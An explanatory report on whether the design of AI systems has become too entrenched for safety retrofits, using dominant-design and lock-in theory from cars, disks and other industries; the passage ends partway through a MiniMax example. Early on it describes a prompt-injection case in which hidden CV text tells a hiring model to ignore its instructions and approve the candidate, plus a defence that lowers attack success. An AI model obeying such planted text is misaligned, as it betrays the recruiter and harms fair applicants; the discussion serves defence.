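# When AI Design Choices Become Too Entrenched for Safety Retrofits

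## The question, and how an AI system is built

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. People who use one give it instructions to follow and usually some data that it should only process, such as a letter or a web page. The model receives both as one continuous stream of text, and nothing in the usual design separates the instructions from the data.

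Writing the task, the input and the output as one sequence of symbols was an easy choice. In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted a single model that could do many tasks, and they introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Such a model has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, because the right output depends on both the input and what the user wants done with it. Some earlier researchers had built separate components for separate tasks. Radford and colleagues used the simpler idea of a single sequence, which dated from 2018. A translation example would be the words "translate to french", then the English text, then the French. Web pages already contain many passages like this, so nobody had to label anything. After training on about 8 million web documents, GPT-2 answered questions about a text as well as three out of four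 systems that had learned from more than 127,000 worked examples.

*Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), a paper on getting models to read a text with a particular question in mind, still puts the text and the instruction one after the other in the same user message. This is harmless when the text is a news story from a research dataset, but less so when a stranger wrote it. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Security researchers call this vulnerability prompt injection, and David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully fix it.

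In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) explain one reason it is hard to separate instructions from data now. Teaching a model two representations of every word, one for instructions and one for data, would take a great deal of training text with each word's role marked, and text from the web has no such marks. They instead took existing models, applied a fixed mathematical rotation to the way these represent data, and trained them a little further. Averaged across models, the success rate of attacks fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one benchmark and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. This is a real improvement from a small change, but some attacks still succeed. The method also requires the surrounding software to mark which text is instructions and which is data, so programs that now send plain text would have to change too.

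Technologies often begin with many competing designs and settle on one. That design then hardens, meaning that it becomes steadily more difficult to change as hardware, tools, skills and standards come to depend on it. At what point has the design of AI hardened so much that people who discover a danger can no longer practically fix it? Which safety measures can they still add at that stage, and which did they need from the start? Fixing dangers in time is difficult because people tend to understand a technology's harms only after it has become hard to change (the Collingridge dilemma).

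Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that early choices about architecture, data, interfaces and training leave "foundational imprints" on later systems, which would be one reason to expect trouble with safety retrofits. The support is mostly historical analogy, with some examples of models whose behaviour reflects their makers' policies, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding. The claim is also too coarse, because an AI system consists of layers that different people decide on, and some layers are far easier to revise than others.

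### Chips and low-level software

Training and running a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and the chips that do them, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), perform many at once. Chip designers decide which operations run fast, how precisely the chip handles numbers, how much memory it has and how quickly it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. One company, NVIDIA, designs the chips for much of the industry. When NVIDIA (2026) announced its Rubin platform in January, it listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the expected adopters. The list is NVIDIA's own, but the chief executives of several of those companies supplied quotations for the announcement.

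Revision is fast. Nvidia aims to bring out a new GPU architecture every couple of years and to update the product family every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). But planning runs well ahead of delivery. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) dates the first public mention of the Rubin chip to June 2024, and Nvidia promised products based on it for the second half of 2026. Designers therefore have to guess what models will look like at least two years out. Their guess is visible in the product: the Rubin GPU contains the third generation of a component called the Transformer Engine, after the model architecture that dominates today. (The arithmetic it speeds up is useful to other architectures as well, so the name overstates how specialised it is.)

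The software layer above the chip turns a researcher's program into instructions the hardware can carry out. Design decisions at this level affect which calculations are easy to write and which run efficiently. One of the two pieces of software that matter most for this report is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its own GPUs. Nvidia alone decides what goes into it. Nvidia described version 13.1 as the largest update since it invented the platform two decades earlier. This version lets programmers describe a calculation in terms of blocks of data and leave the hardware details to the software, and Nvidia promises that code written this way will run on its future GPUs.

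PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that researchers use to write and train models, has broader ownership. It belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, and PyTorch's *Announcements* (2026) show the Chinese chip maker Cambricon and the cloud company Alibaba Cloud joining as members in September. For 2026, its maintainers planned a release every two months instead of every quarter. They do phase out older features, as when version 2.10 deprecated TorchScript, a way of packaging models, in favour of a newer one.

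Both of the bottom layers change all the time, but that does not make them easy to replace. One such change, a promise that today's code will run on tomorrow's chips, gives programmers another reason to stay.

### Architecture and training

A language model processes text as tokens rather than as letters or words. Tokens are chunks of text, each with its own number in a fixed dictionary. Llama 3's dictionary has 128,000 entries. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) illustrates that "picture" is a single token in this dictionary, while "picnic" is two, "pic" and "nic". Developers create the dictionary before they train the model, and it is a compromise. Radford and colleagues considered having GPT-2 process raw bytes, which can represent any text, but such models performed worse at the time, so they merged frequent combinations of bytes into larger units. Until recently,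 language models could not count the r's in "strawberry", and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) attributes this to their receiving tokens instead of individual letters.

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use.

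The architecture is the plan for how a model's weights and calculations fit together. Nearly all leading models use some form of the transformer, a network built around a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention calculates how relevant the other available tokens are and draws in information from them accordingly. This gives the model direct access to anything earlier in the text. However, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

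The research teams who develop a model choose its architecture, and they can choose a different one for each new model. Even so, Raschka remarks in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, on how similar recent models still are to GPT-2 after seven years, although developers have replaced many of the parts. Raschka also writes in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the largest and most capable models with downloadable weights are all still transformers that generate one token at a time.

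Tan and colleagues, however, looked only at attention and found designs diversifying across 59 documented releases from 14 model families. A growing number are hybrids, in which some layers use full attention and others use a mechanism that needs less computation because it compresses the earlier text into a summary. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 as examples. The overall outline has held even though attention, one of its most important parts, is still changing. Companies that keep their designs secret may be doing something else, which would not show up in a survey of public documents.

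Training comes next. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model works through an immense corpus and adjusts its weights so as to predict each next token better. In symbols, it learns to assign a probability to a whole text as a product of small predictions,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token. The formula has no place for who wrote a token or what it is for, which is the single stream of text again in mathematical form.

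The developer decides what goes into the corpus and how large the model will be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers therefore pretrain each new base model only once. They keep existing models current in cheaper ways, such as training them further on smaller datasets and giving them access to databases of recent facts.

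Post-training covers the later phases, in which developers shape how the model behaves. They may train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward or penalty for each output and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earns rewards. The reward can reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied, so a base model may go through many revisions. If the weights are public, outsiders can continue post-training for their own purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger training runs.

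### Interfaces, tools and products

A finished model still needs a way to receive requests. Chat models come with a template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where a user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. The model's developer chooses the template, and others adapt to it. The experiments in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, for instance, use each model's template exactly as released. The markers are ordinary tokens in the same stream as everything else. Other programs send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one piece of software to call another.

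At this level, developers also decide what a model can do besides write. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a store of notes, with much less human supervision than a chatbot. The software that connects the model to its tools can come from the model's developer or from any company that builds on the model. This software has no regular revision schedule. A developer can rewrite it without changing the model's weights, but changing an interface that many outside programs use creates work for the owners of all those programs.

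The top layer is the product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web search and content checks. The product's owner decides who may use it, for what, and under which safeguards, and can change these decisions in response to what users do. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model also makes these decisions but has no control over the layers below. The product is usually the easiest layer to change. Published model weights are a major exception, because the developer cannot recall them.

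### Two ways of making a system safe, and three meanings of "paradigm"

A safety retrofit is a safety measure added after the design it applies to was fixed. A simple example is an output filter, a separate program that checks what the model has written and blocks harmful text before the user sees it. Because the filter is separate, the operator can install or improve it without retraining the model, but anyone who has the weights can also run the model without it.

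Built-in safety is a safety property that results from the architecture or the main training process. For example, if developers remove documents containing dangerous knowledge before pretraining, the model has less opportunity to learn it, and there is no separate safety component for a user to switch off. But if a developer discovers after pretraining that a whole category of documents should have been left out, filtering the corpus again will not change the weights, which already reflect those documents. The developer must either pay for another pretraining run or try to suppress the knowledge by post-training, which is a retrofit.

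The distinction therefore depends on which layer is being considered. Post-training happens before release, and its effects look like part of the model to a customer. But it comes after the architecture and pretraining corpus have been chosen, and it has to work with whatever they produced.

The word "paradigm" needs similar care, because people use it in broader and narrower senses. It can mean an architecture, such as the transformer, or a training recipe, such as pretraining on web text followed by reinforcement learning. It can also mean a whole approach to building AI, such as deep learning, in which networks learn from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote by hand, as in older systems. The paradigm may have hardened in some of these senses and not in others. For example, hybrid models are already replacing some of the attention in transformers, but they are still deep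 learning.

The choice of meaning also affects where one looks for a remedy. The fault for mixing instructions with data lies mostly in the training recipe and the interface, even though the transformer is what reads the stream. A new architecture could therefore replace the transformer and leave the problem in place, as would happen with a hybrid that used the same training text and chat template. The rotation that Zverev and colleagues tested doesn't depend on the transformer either, since it can be fitted to any model that begins by turning tokens into numerical representations.

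## What a technological paradigm and a dominant design are

The study of technology took the word "paradigm" from the philosophy of science. In the 1960s Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of accepted ideas and model solutions from which they learn which problems are worth working on and what counts as a solution. Most research then fills in details, until unsolved problems pile up and a rival paradigm takes over. The economist Dosi (1982) applied the idea to engineering in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. In his account, engineers in a field also share an outlook, a set of procedures, and a view of which problems matter and what knowledge will solve them.

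Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002) later spelled out in *Technology and the Economy* what a paradigm includes. Some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning it exists in engineers' habits and firms' procedures and nobody could write all of it down. Practitioners also share rules of thumb for doing things and improving them. Often they also have a basic template of the product, which they keep modifying for years.

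A technological trajectory is the path of improvement within a paradigm. One can trace it in the speed, range and take-off weight of aircraft, or in the number of transistors on a microprocessor chip, which has grown exponentially for decades (Moore's law). As a first approximation, Dosi and colleagues expect a trajectory to keep roughly the same direction when prices and market conditions change, because engineers search close to what they already know and build on their last success. If they are right, customers who start asking for a safer product may redirect research less than one would think.

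The analogy with Kuhn's account of science is loose. Scientists publish their work and judge one another's, whereas competing firms keep much of what they know secret, and buyers strongly influence which technologies survive. Still, the concept helps distinguish the several meanings of "paradigm" in AI. Deep learning fits Dosi's description well, as a shared way of solving problems that leaves room for many architectures. The transformer is closer to a template within that paradigm, and the literature calls such a template a dominant design.

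### Dominant designs and the car industry

A dominant design is a configuration that most of an industry adopts and that later products change only in detail. William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea in the 1970s, largely from the history of cars. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes three phases. In the fluid phase, firms sell crude, expensive products to a few customers who badly want them. Nobody knows yet what most buyers will need, and firms use general-purpose machines and skilled workers, so they can change the product cheaply. In the transitional phase, sales grow and at least one design becomes stable enough to make in volume. The specific phase begins once a dominant design has emerged. Firms compete mainly on price and build special-purpose factories around the product, and even a minor alteration may require other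 changes to both.

Ford went through all of this in about two decades. Between 1905 and 1909 the company sold cars with five different engines, of two to six cylinders, and its factory worked much like a craft workshop. It then introduced the Model T, and within 15 years it was making two million engines of that one design a year in what was then the most efficient plant in the world. Over that time it changed the car only incrementally.

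The Model T was less clearly the dominant design of the whole industry. Abernathy and Utterback's theory predicts that the number of firms will peak at about the time a dominant design appears and then fall sharply. According to Utterback, the number of American car makers kept rising until 1923, 14 years after the Model T, when it reached 75, and 23 of them left or merged in the next two years. He connects the fall with a different innovation, the closed all-steel body, which Dodge introduced in 1923 and 80% of American cars had by 1926. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, add two more candidates from Abernathy's own work, the internal combustion engine in 1902 and the V-8 engine in the 1930s. With so many possible dates, a historian can nearly always find a dominant design close to a wave of exits.

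In *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson doubt that the emergence of a dominant design is what drives firms out of an industry. They argue that firms often start leaving in larger numbers long before then, because one product sells unexpectedly well and competitors cannot afford to adjust. Their example is, again, the Model T. Their argument is consistent with cars becoming much more alike and harder to change, but it means that a count of firms is a poor way to date when that happened.

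### Components and the links between them

A dominant design consists of a product's components and its architecture, which is the way the components fit and work together. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) defines a component as a physically distinct piece of a product that embodies a core design concept and does a particular job. In a room fan, the motor is a component, and its core design concept is using electricity to turn the blade. The dominant design for the car included the gasoline engine, the transmission and drive train that connected it to the wheels, and the decision to mount the engine on a frame instead of on the axles.

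An innovation can change the concepts, the links, both or neither, which gives four kinds:

| Kind of innovation | Concepts behind the components | Links between components | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Kept | Kept | A ceiling fan gets a better blade or a stronger motor |
| Modular | Replaced | Kept | A telephone gets a digital dialling device instead of an analogue one |
| Architectural | Kept | Changed | A maker of ceiling fans moves to small portable ones |
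| Radical | Replaced | Changed | Central air conditioning replaces the fan |

Henderson and Clark treat the differences between these kinds of innovation as matters of degree. They were most interested in architectural innovation, because it looks easy but often isn't. For example, Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but in the mid-1970s its competitors began selling smaller and more reliable machines. These machines required little new science, yet Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time.

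Henderson and Clark's explanation is about what organisations learn. While designs are still competing, engineers have to understand many ways of putting a product together. Once one design wins, they stop reconsidering the basic choices and study the components instead. The firm's knowledge of how the components fit together becomes part of its routines, including who talks to whom and which problems people look for, where it is hard to notice and harder to correct. A design can therefore become entrenched inside a company even if its machinery would allow a change.

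Henderson and Clark use "architecture" more broadly than machine learning researchers usually do, since their term would also cover how a model connects to the software around it. The method that Zverev and colleagues used to separate instructions from data is partly an architectural innovation under Henderson and Clark's classification, because it also requires changes to the surrounding programs.

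### A test, and three industries

The definitions above don't include a threshold for how common a design must be. Anderson and Tushman set one in their 1990 study, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*. To count as dominant, a single configuration, or a narrow range of them, had to account for more than 50% of new product sales and then keep a 50% share for at least four years. For technologies that firms install rather than sell to consumers, such as cement kilns, they counted new installations instead of sales.

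One study covered cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. In each industry, a technological breakthrough (a "discontinuity") set off an "era of ferment", in which firms tried out many versions. A single standard generally followed unless patents got in the way. How long the ferment lasted depended partly on whether the breakthrough built on existing firms' skills or made those skills obsolete.

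The first version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design. Better-performing versions also already existed when the industry settled on a dominant design. The DC-3 airliner of the 1930s is a similar case from outside the study. Utterback notes that it was the most economical large, fast plane that could fly long distances, though not the largest, fastest or longest-range aircraft of its day. No major innovation in commercial aircraft followed until the jets of the 1950s. An industry can evidently have good reasons to settle on a design that is not the best on any particular measure, and safety could be one of the measures on which the design falls short.

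Sales always peaked after the dominant design had emerged, as might be expected, since sales of a successful new product tend to grow for years anyway. This matters for retrofits because most units are sold after a design becomes dominant, so a flaw in the design will be in most of them.

Anderson and Tushman also found that most technical progress took place during the eras of ferment. This does not seem to hold in every industry. Christensen, Suarez and Utterback report in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (1996) that the inflation-adjusted cost of storing a megabyte on a hard disk fell from about $22 in 1984 to $3.30 in 1990, while the industry was converging on one design and afterwards. A field that is improving rapidly may therefore have already settled on a design.

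### Recognising a dominant design as it forms

People who want to build safety into a design before it becomes entrenched would like to know when that is about to happen, but Anderson and Tushman thought people can identify a dominant design only in retrospect. Their test makes this true by definition, because nobody can confirm a four-year run until four years have passed.

Utterback and Fernando Suárez took the other side. Suárez and Utterback (1995), in *Dominant designs and the survival of firms*, relied on the knowledge of industry experts to say when a dominant design had occurred, which in principle allows a judgement at the time. (They used it on industries whose history was already on record, so their experts had the benefit of hindsight too.) Utterback also passes on a list of early signs from George White, who suggested in 1978 that a future dominant design usually has several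 of these qualities:

- It removes a basic technical limit without imposing a severe new one.
- It makes possible improvements in other parts of the product more valuable.
- It opens new markets.
- It builds on existing operations instead of replacing them.

These are sensible signs to look for, but the list includes no threshold for how many are enough. Before trusting it, a reader would also want to know how many failed designs had the same qualities.

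Hard disks allow a rough check, because Christensen and colleagues had records of the technologies in each firm's models each year. The dominant design combined four innovations: a sealed housing (the Winchester architecture), a flat motor under the spindle, a particular motor for moving the read/write heads, and control electronics inside the drive. These came from four companies. In 1983 a fifth, Maxtor, announced the first drive with all four, and by 1990 they were standard in 98% of drives.

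An observer in the early 1980s could have predicted some of this. The sealed housing went from 1% of newly introduced drives in 1975 to 12% in 1980 and 88% in 1985, and the reason for its success was clear. Without dust, the heads could fly much closer to the disk and pack the data more densely. The motor that moved the heads would have been harder to predict. In 1982, 42% of new drives used a cheap stepper motor, which moves in fixed steps. But disks expand and contract with temperature, so a track of data was not always where a fixed step would land, and by 1986 this clearly limited how closely manufacturers could space the tracks. Nearly the whole industry went back to an older type of motor that could adjust continuously.

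The disk drive evidence favours a position between the two camps. Engineers who understand why a part works can sometimes see early that it will last, but a large market share on its own is a poor guide, and predicting the complete configuration is harder than predicting one element. Murmann and Frenken ease the dispute somewhat by treating dominance as a matter of degree, so that researchers can assess each year how dominant a design has become without waiting to classify it as dominant or not.

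### Why some parts are hard to change

Murmann and Frenken reviewed the empirical studies they could find and found that researchers had identified dominant designs at very different levels, from whole helicopters to the tape format of video recorders. Their framework treats a product as a nested hierarchy. An aircraft contains wings, the wings contain flaps, and the flaps consist of a lattice, a skin and rivets. Each level can go through its own cycle of experiment, selection and refinement, so the wing design may be settled while the engine design is not. This resolves much of the confusion about cars, because the combustion engine, the V-8 and the steel body can each be a dominant design at its own level.

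To compare designs, one must know which belong to the same class. Murmann and Frenken classify them by operational principle, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for how the parts of a device interact to achieve its purpose. In 1809 George Cayley proposed a flying machine with a fixed wing for lift and a separate source of forward thrust, instead of flapping wings that had to do both. All aeroplanes since have worked on that principle. A helicopter gets lift and thrust from the same rotor, so it belongs to a different class, and helicopter designs should not be counted when deciding whether aeroplanes have a dominant design.

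Within a class, designers still face a huge number of possible combinations, which together make up the design space. Murmann and Frenken take the example of early gliders, for which experimenters had tried variants along nine dimensions, including the number of wings, their arrangement and the wingspan. Multiplying the options gives

$$80 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 20 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 12{,}960{,}000$$

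possible gliders. If everyone agrees on the first four dimensions, 6,000 remain. Settling part of a design makes the search more than 2,000 times smaller, which is a real benefit and one reason why engineers are reluctant to reopen the question.

Some design choices matter more than others. Murmann and Frenken define the pleiotropy of a component as the number of the product's functions that change when the component changes. The term comes from biology, where a gene's pleiotropy is the number of traits it affects. Components with high pleiotropy form the core of a product, and those with low pleiotropy form the periphery. A dominant design exists when most designs in a class use the same technologies for their core components, however much their peripheral components differ.

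Their smallest example is a car with three components and two functions:

| Function | Engine | Tyres | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Affects it | Affects it | No effect |
| Safety | No effect | Affects it | Affects it |
| Pleiotropy | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An engineer who wants a faster car can work on the engine without affecting safety. New tyres might also make the car faster, but they would change its safety too, and a loss of safety could cancel the gain in speed. This makes the tyres the core component of the system. Once their design is fixed, engineers can improve the engine and the steering independently.

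The risk of changing a component grows with the number of functions it affects. A working product already performs tolerably on most of its functions, often after years of adjustment, and changing a core component disturbs many of them at once. As a toy calculation, suppose that a change has an even chance of leaving each affected function no worse, independently of the others. The chance that nothing gets worse is then $(1/2)^k$ for a component with pleiotropy $k$, which is one in two for the engine, one in four for the tyres, and one in 32 for a component that affects five functions. Murmann and Frenken use a milder criterion, under which a large gain in one function can outweigh a small loss in another. They also conclude that a change is less likely to succeed when it affects more functions, and cite a formal proof for genes by Lee Altenberg.

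Core components sometimes change, but the new version often performs worse at first, and engineers have to alter many other parts or rearrange the whole product before the change improves it. That takes time and money, which is why most work after a dominant design emerges goes into peripheral parts. Murmann and Frenken's examples of these in cars include lamps, seats and the catalyst. A catalyst cleans the exhaust after the engine has produced it, so manufacturers could reduce one of the car's harms without giving up the combustion engine. An output filter on a language model is in a similar position. This kind of addition would be much less suited to a harm that comes from the core itself.

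Interfaces can belong to the core too. In a larger example with 12 components and nine functions, an interface standard affects all nine functions, while most components affect only one or two. The standard divides the product into two groups of parts that engineers can improve separately. Companies may then sell hundreds of varieties of the parts, but the product still has a dominant design because every variety depends on the same interface. By this reasoning, the single stream of instructions and data could be more of a core component than many parts of the network that processes it.

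The method's weakness is that it depends on the judgement of whoever fills in the map. In a real car, a more powerful engine affects safety, and marking that in the table would raise the engine's pleiotropy to two. The analyst also chooses which functions to list. If the table had left out safety, the tyres would have looked as peripheral as the steering wheel does now. Murmann and Frenken's functions are the ones that users value, so the map may omit a danger that users have not noticed.

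### Five explanations of why one design wins

Murmann and Frenken found five explanations in the literature for how a design becomes dominant. Abernathy and Utterback held that the dominant design is the best technical compromise among the things users want, which forces other producers to imitate it. Other researchers point to economies of scale, in which a design that happens to take an early lead becomes cheaper to make, and this extends the lead. Network effects have a similar result, since a fax machine is worth more to its owner when many other people have a compatible one.

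A fourth group of researchers emphasises strategy. Sony's Betamax video recorder reached the market before JVC's VHS, but JVC licensed its design to many other manufacturers and won. Finally, ordinary market competition may never produce a dominant design for some complex and expensive products. For nuclear power stations and flight simulators, many parties with a stake in the technology negotiated the design.

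Only the first of these explanations gives much reason to think the winning design is good. Even then, the design is the best compromise among the functions people cared about at the time, and it doesn't take into account dangers discovered later. Under scale and network effects, which economists group together as increasing returns, a chance event early on can be enough to decide the outcome. The explanations are compatible, and Murmann and Frenken expect their importance to vary with the technology, its users and its political setting. For AI, this means the transformer's success is some evidence of its technical merit and very little evidence of its safety.

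### When products last only months

Cement kilns stay in use for decades, so four years is a short time in that industry. AI companies replace their models within months, so no single model could hold half the market for four years. Under a literal reading of Anderson and Tushman's test, AI would therefore have no dominant design, however similar the models were.

Hard disks had a milder form of this problem. Christensen and colleagues report that the average design cycle fell from about 30 months to 12 as the dominant design took hold. Individual drives were replaced faster, disks shrank and motors sped up, all within the same architecture. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to the core components that successive products share. In AI, the obvious candidate is the transformer, which dates from 2017, though the result will depend on which of its parts count as core.

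Choosing how to measure time is harder. Murmann and Frenken point out that any technology looks frozen if checked every millisecond and chaotic if checked every thousand years, and they ask researchers to state the interval they use. One could count product generations instead of years. Four years covered fewer than two generations of hard disks at the old pace and four at the new one. For a company that releases a model every four months, four years would cover twelve. Requiring a design to survive twelve generations is demanding, and it may seem fairer to require three or four, which would take little more than a year.

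But a year of popularity in a fast-moving field could easily be a fashion, and a year is shorter than the lead time of a new chip. Calendar time is the better measure of how hard a design has become to change, because the factories, chips and trained engineers that depend on the design are not replaced any faster when products are. The drawback is delay, since two generations of chips may have been made with a design in mind by the time it passes a four-year test.

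## How hardware, tools and skills entrench a design

If AI companies keep choosing the same design for new models when they could change it, part of the reason may be that earlier adopters have made it more valuable. People who use a design find its faults, write tools for it and train others in it, and the next adopter benefits from most of this work without repeating it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of these increasing returns and concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not free an economy once chance has locked it into an inferior technology.

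### How a small lead becomes permanent

Suppose designs A and B do the same job. Adopters of two equally common types arrive one at a time in random order. Each must choose a design on arrival and can't switch later. Before anyone has adopted either design, one type values A at 10 and B at 8, while the other values A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption of a design then adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who arrives later.

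If $n_A$ people have adopted A and $n_B$ have adopted B, someone who started out preferring A will choose B when

$$8 + 0.1\,n_B > 10 + 0.1\,n_A, \quad \text{that is, when } n_B - n_A > 20.$$

Likewise, someone who started out preferring B will choose A once A leads by more than 20. Until one design has such a lead, everybody picks their favourite, so the lead moves up or down by one at random, as if decided by coin tosses. With these numbers, the lead eventually reaches 21, after 441 adopters on average ($21^2$), and each design is equally likely to get there first. After that, both types choose the leading design, so its lead keeps growing. An observer who knew everybody's preferences could be sure that one design would take over, but could not predict which.

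The model also shows why timing matters for safety. Suppose B is safer, and every adopter values this at 1. If people know this from the beginning, those who prefer A will switch to B once B leads by more than 10 adopters, while those who prefer B will switch to A only once A leads by more than 30. This raises B's chance of winning from 50% to about 74%. If they find out only when A is 121 adopters ahead, it changes nothing, because even those who first preferred B now value A 10.1 more, and safety adds only 1 to B's value. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, Arthur (1983) noted that a small subsidy for the losing design has no effect at this stage, while one large enough to work drives out the winner instead.

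Arthur noted that not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two designs can also coexist if the benefits of further adoption eventually level off. He thought the most common real cases of lock-in did not follow his model exactly. In these cases, an industry adopts a design for good engineering reasons, but conditions later change, and by then users and their machinery have adapted to the original choice. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. The late discovery of a danger is one such change, so an industry can be stuck with a dangerous design even if bad luck played no part in its adoption.

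AI also differs from the model in that the model's adopters choose once, while AI companies choose again every few months. A company's old AI models don't constrain it very much, but everything else it would have to replace, such as hardware, tools and skills, could.

### What has to be replaced along with the design

A product's complementary assets are the things it needs to be useful and profitable. The term comes from David Teece's 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, which asked why inventors so often lose the profits to somebody else. Part of his answer was that somebody else owns the factories, sales networks and repair shops. Some of these assets are generic, such as a running-shoe factory that can make a new kind of running shoe with little alteration. Others are specialised. Mazda's rotary-engine cars needed repair shops that could service them, and the shops'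 rotary tools and training were worth little without Mazda's cars.

When a new design arrives, generic assets stay about as useful as before, while specialised ones lose much of their value. In AI, the buildings, power supply and cooling of a data centre are very generic. GPUs are somewhat less so, but nearly all deep learning consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which GPUs do well. A company can therefore own billions of dollars' worth of chips that tie it to deep learning but not closely to the transformer. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, can be extremely specialised. A kernel that engineers have spent months tuning for attention is worthless to a model without attention.

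Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described how such assets affect research in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it suits the hardware and software available at the time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning, now the dominant paradigm. Researchers had most of the methods for training deep networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks need a great many calculations done at once, and the computers of the time were built to do them one after another. This held deep learning back for a couple of decades, until researchers turned to GPUs, which suited the networks although companies had developed them for video games. Hooker recounts that in 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later researchers did the same task with two cores and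 four GPUs.

The spiking neural network, whose neurons respond only when their inputs change, may be a current loser of the hardware lottery. Such networks could use much less energy, and researchers have proposed them since the 1990s. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, argue that they have failed to catch on largely because they fit standard hardware badly. But hardware does not explain every neglected idea. Fishman and Hancox-Li also point out that biological neurons transform each input before adding the inputs up, whereas artificial ones add first. Copying the biological order would often take a single line of code, but hardly anyone does it. Most researchers adopt what improves their results, whether or not it resembles a brain.

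Software entrenches some choices more deeply than others. Nearly all deep learning uses backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to calculate how each weight contributed to an error. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe modern deep learning libraries as essentially engines for doing this automatically. A researcher who wants to replace attention can still use PyTorch for the rest of the work, but one who wants to train networks without backpropagation will find PyTorch much less useful.

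Even a modest change to attention needs new low-level software to be worthwhile. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the Chinese company MiniMax in which each token attends only to the most relevant blocks of the earlier text. At a million tokens, this reduces the attention calculations for each token by a factor of 28.4. The measured speed-up on Nvidia's H800 GPU was 14.2 times for reading the text and 7.6 times for writing the answer, because finding the right blocks takes time and the GPU has to fetch data in a less regular pattern. MiniMax had to write its own kernels to get even these speed-ups. At 128,000 tokens, PyTorch's general-purpose function for selecting the highest-scoring blocks took about five times as long as MiniMax's. Full attention once needed similar work, but others have already done it and anyone can use the results.

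The systems that serve models to users also contain specialised parts. For example, many requests begin with the same long passage, and a server can save time by storing the model's calculations for that passage (prefix caching). With ordinary attention, the server stores an entry for each token and can reuse the entries for as much of a new request's opening as matches. If a model instead compresses earlier text into one running summary, the server can reuse the work for a shared passage only if it saved the summary exactly where that passage ends.

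Skills also entrench a design, although they are harder to price. Fishman and Hancox-Li observe that researchers who work on images can now read papers about language without special training, because both fields use transformers. This is convenient, but it means that abandoning the transformer would disrupt both fields at once. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues more generally that improvements in AI hardware and software reinforce each other, and that the dependence between chips, cloud services, models and applications favours companies that control several of these layers. Moggi's argument is mainly about why a few firms dominate. Their control might even make a design easier to replace, since a company that controls several layers can change them together.

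### MiniMax returns to full attention, and leaves it again

MiniMax provides the best documented case of an AI company reversing a change of architecture. Its Text-01 model combined full attention with linear attention, which uses less compute and keeps only a running summary of the earlier text. In late 2025 the company released M2, which used full attention in every layer. After many people asked why, the head of pretraining explained the decision in a blog post.

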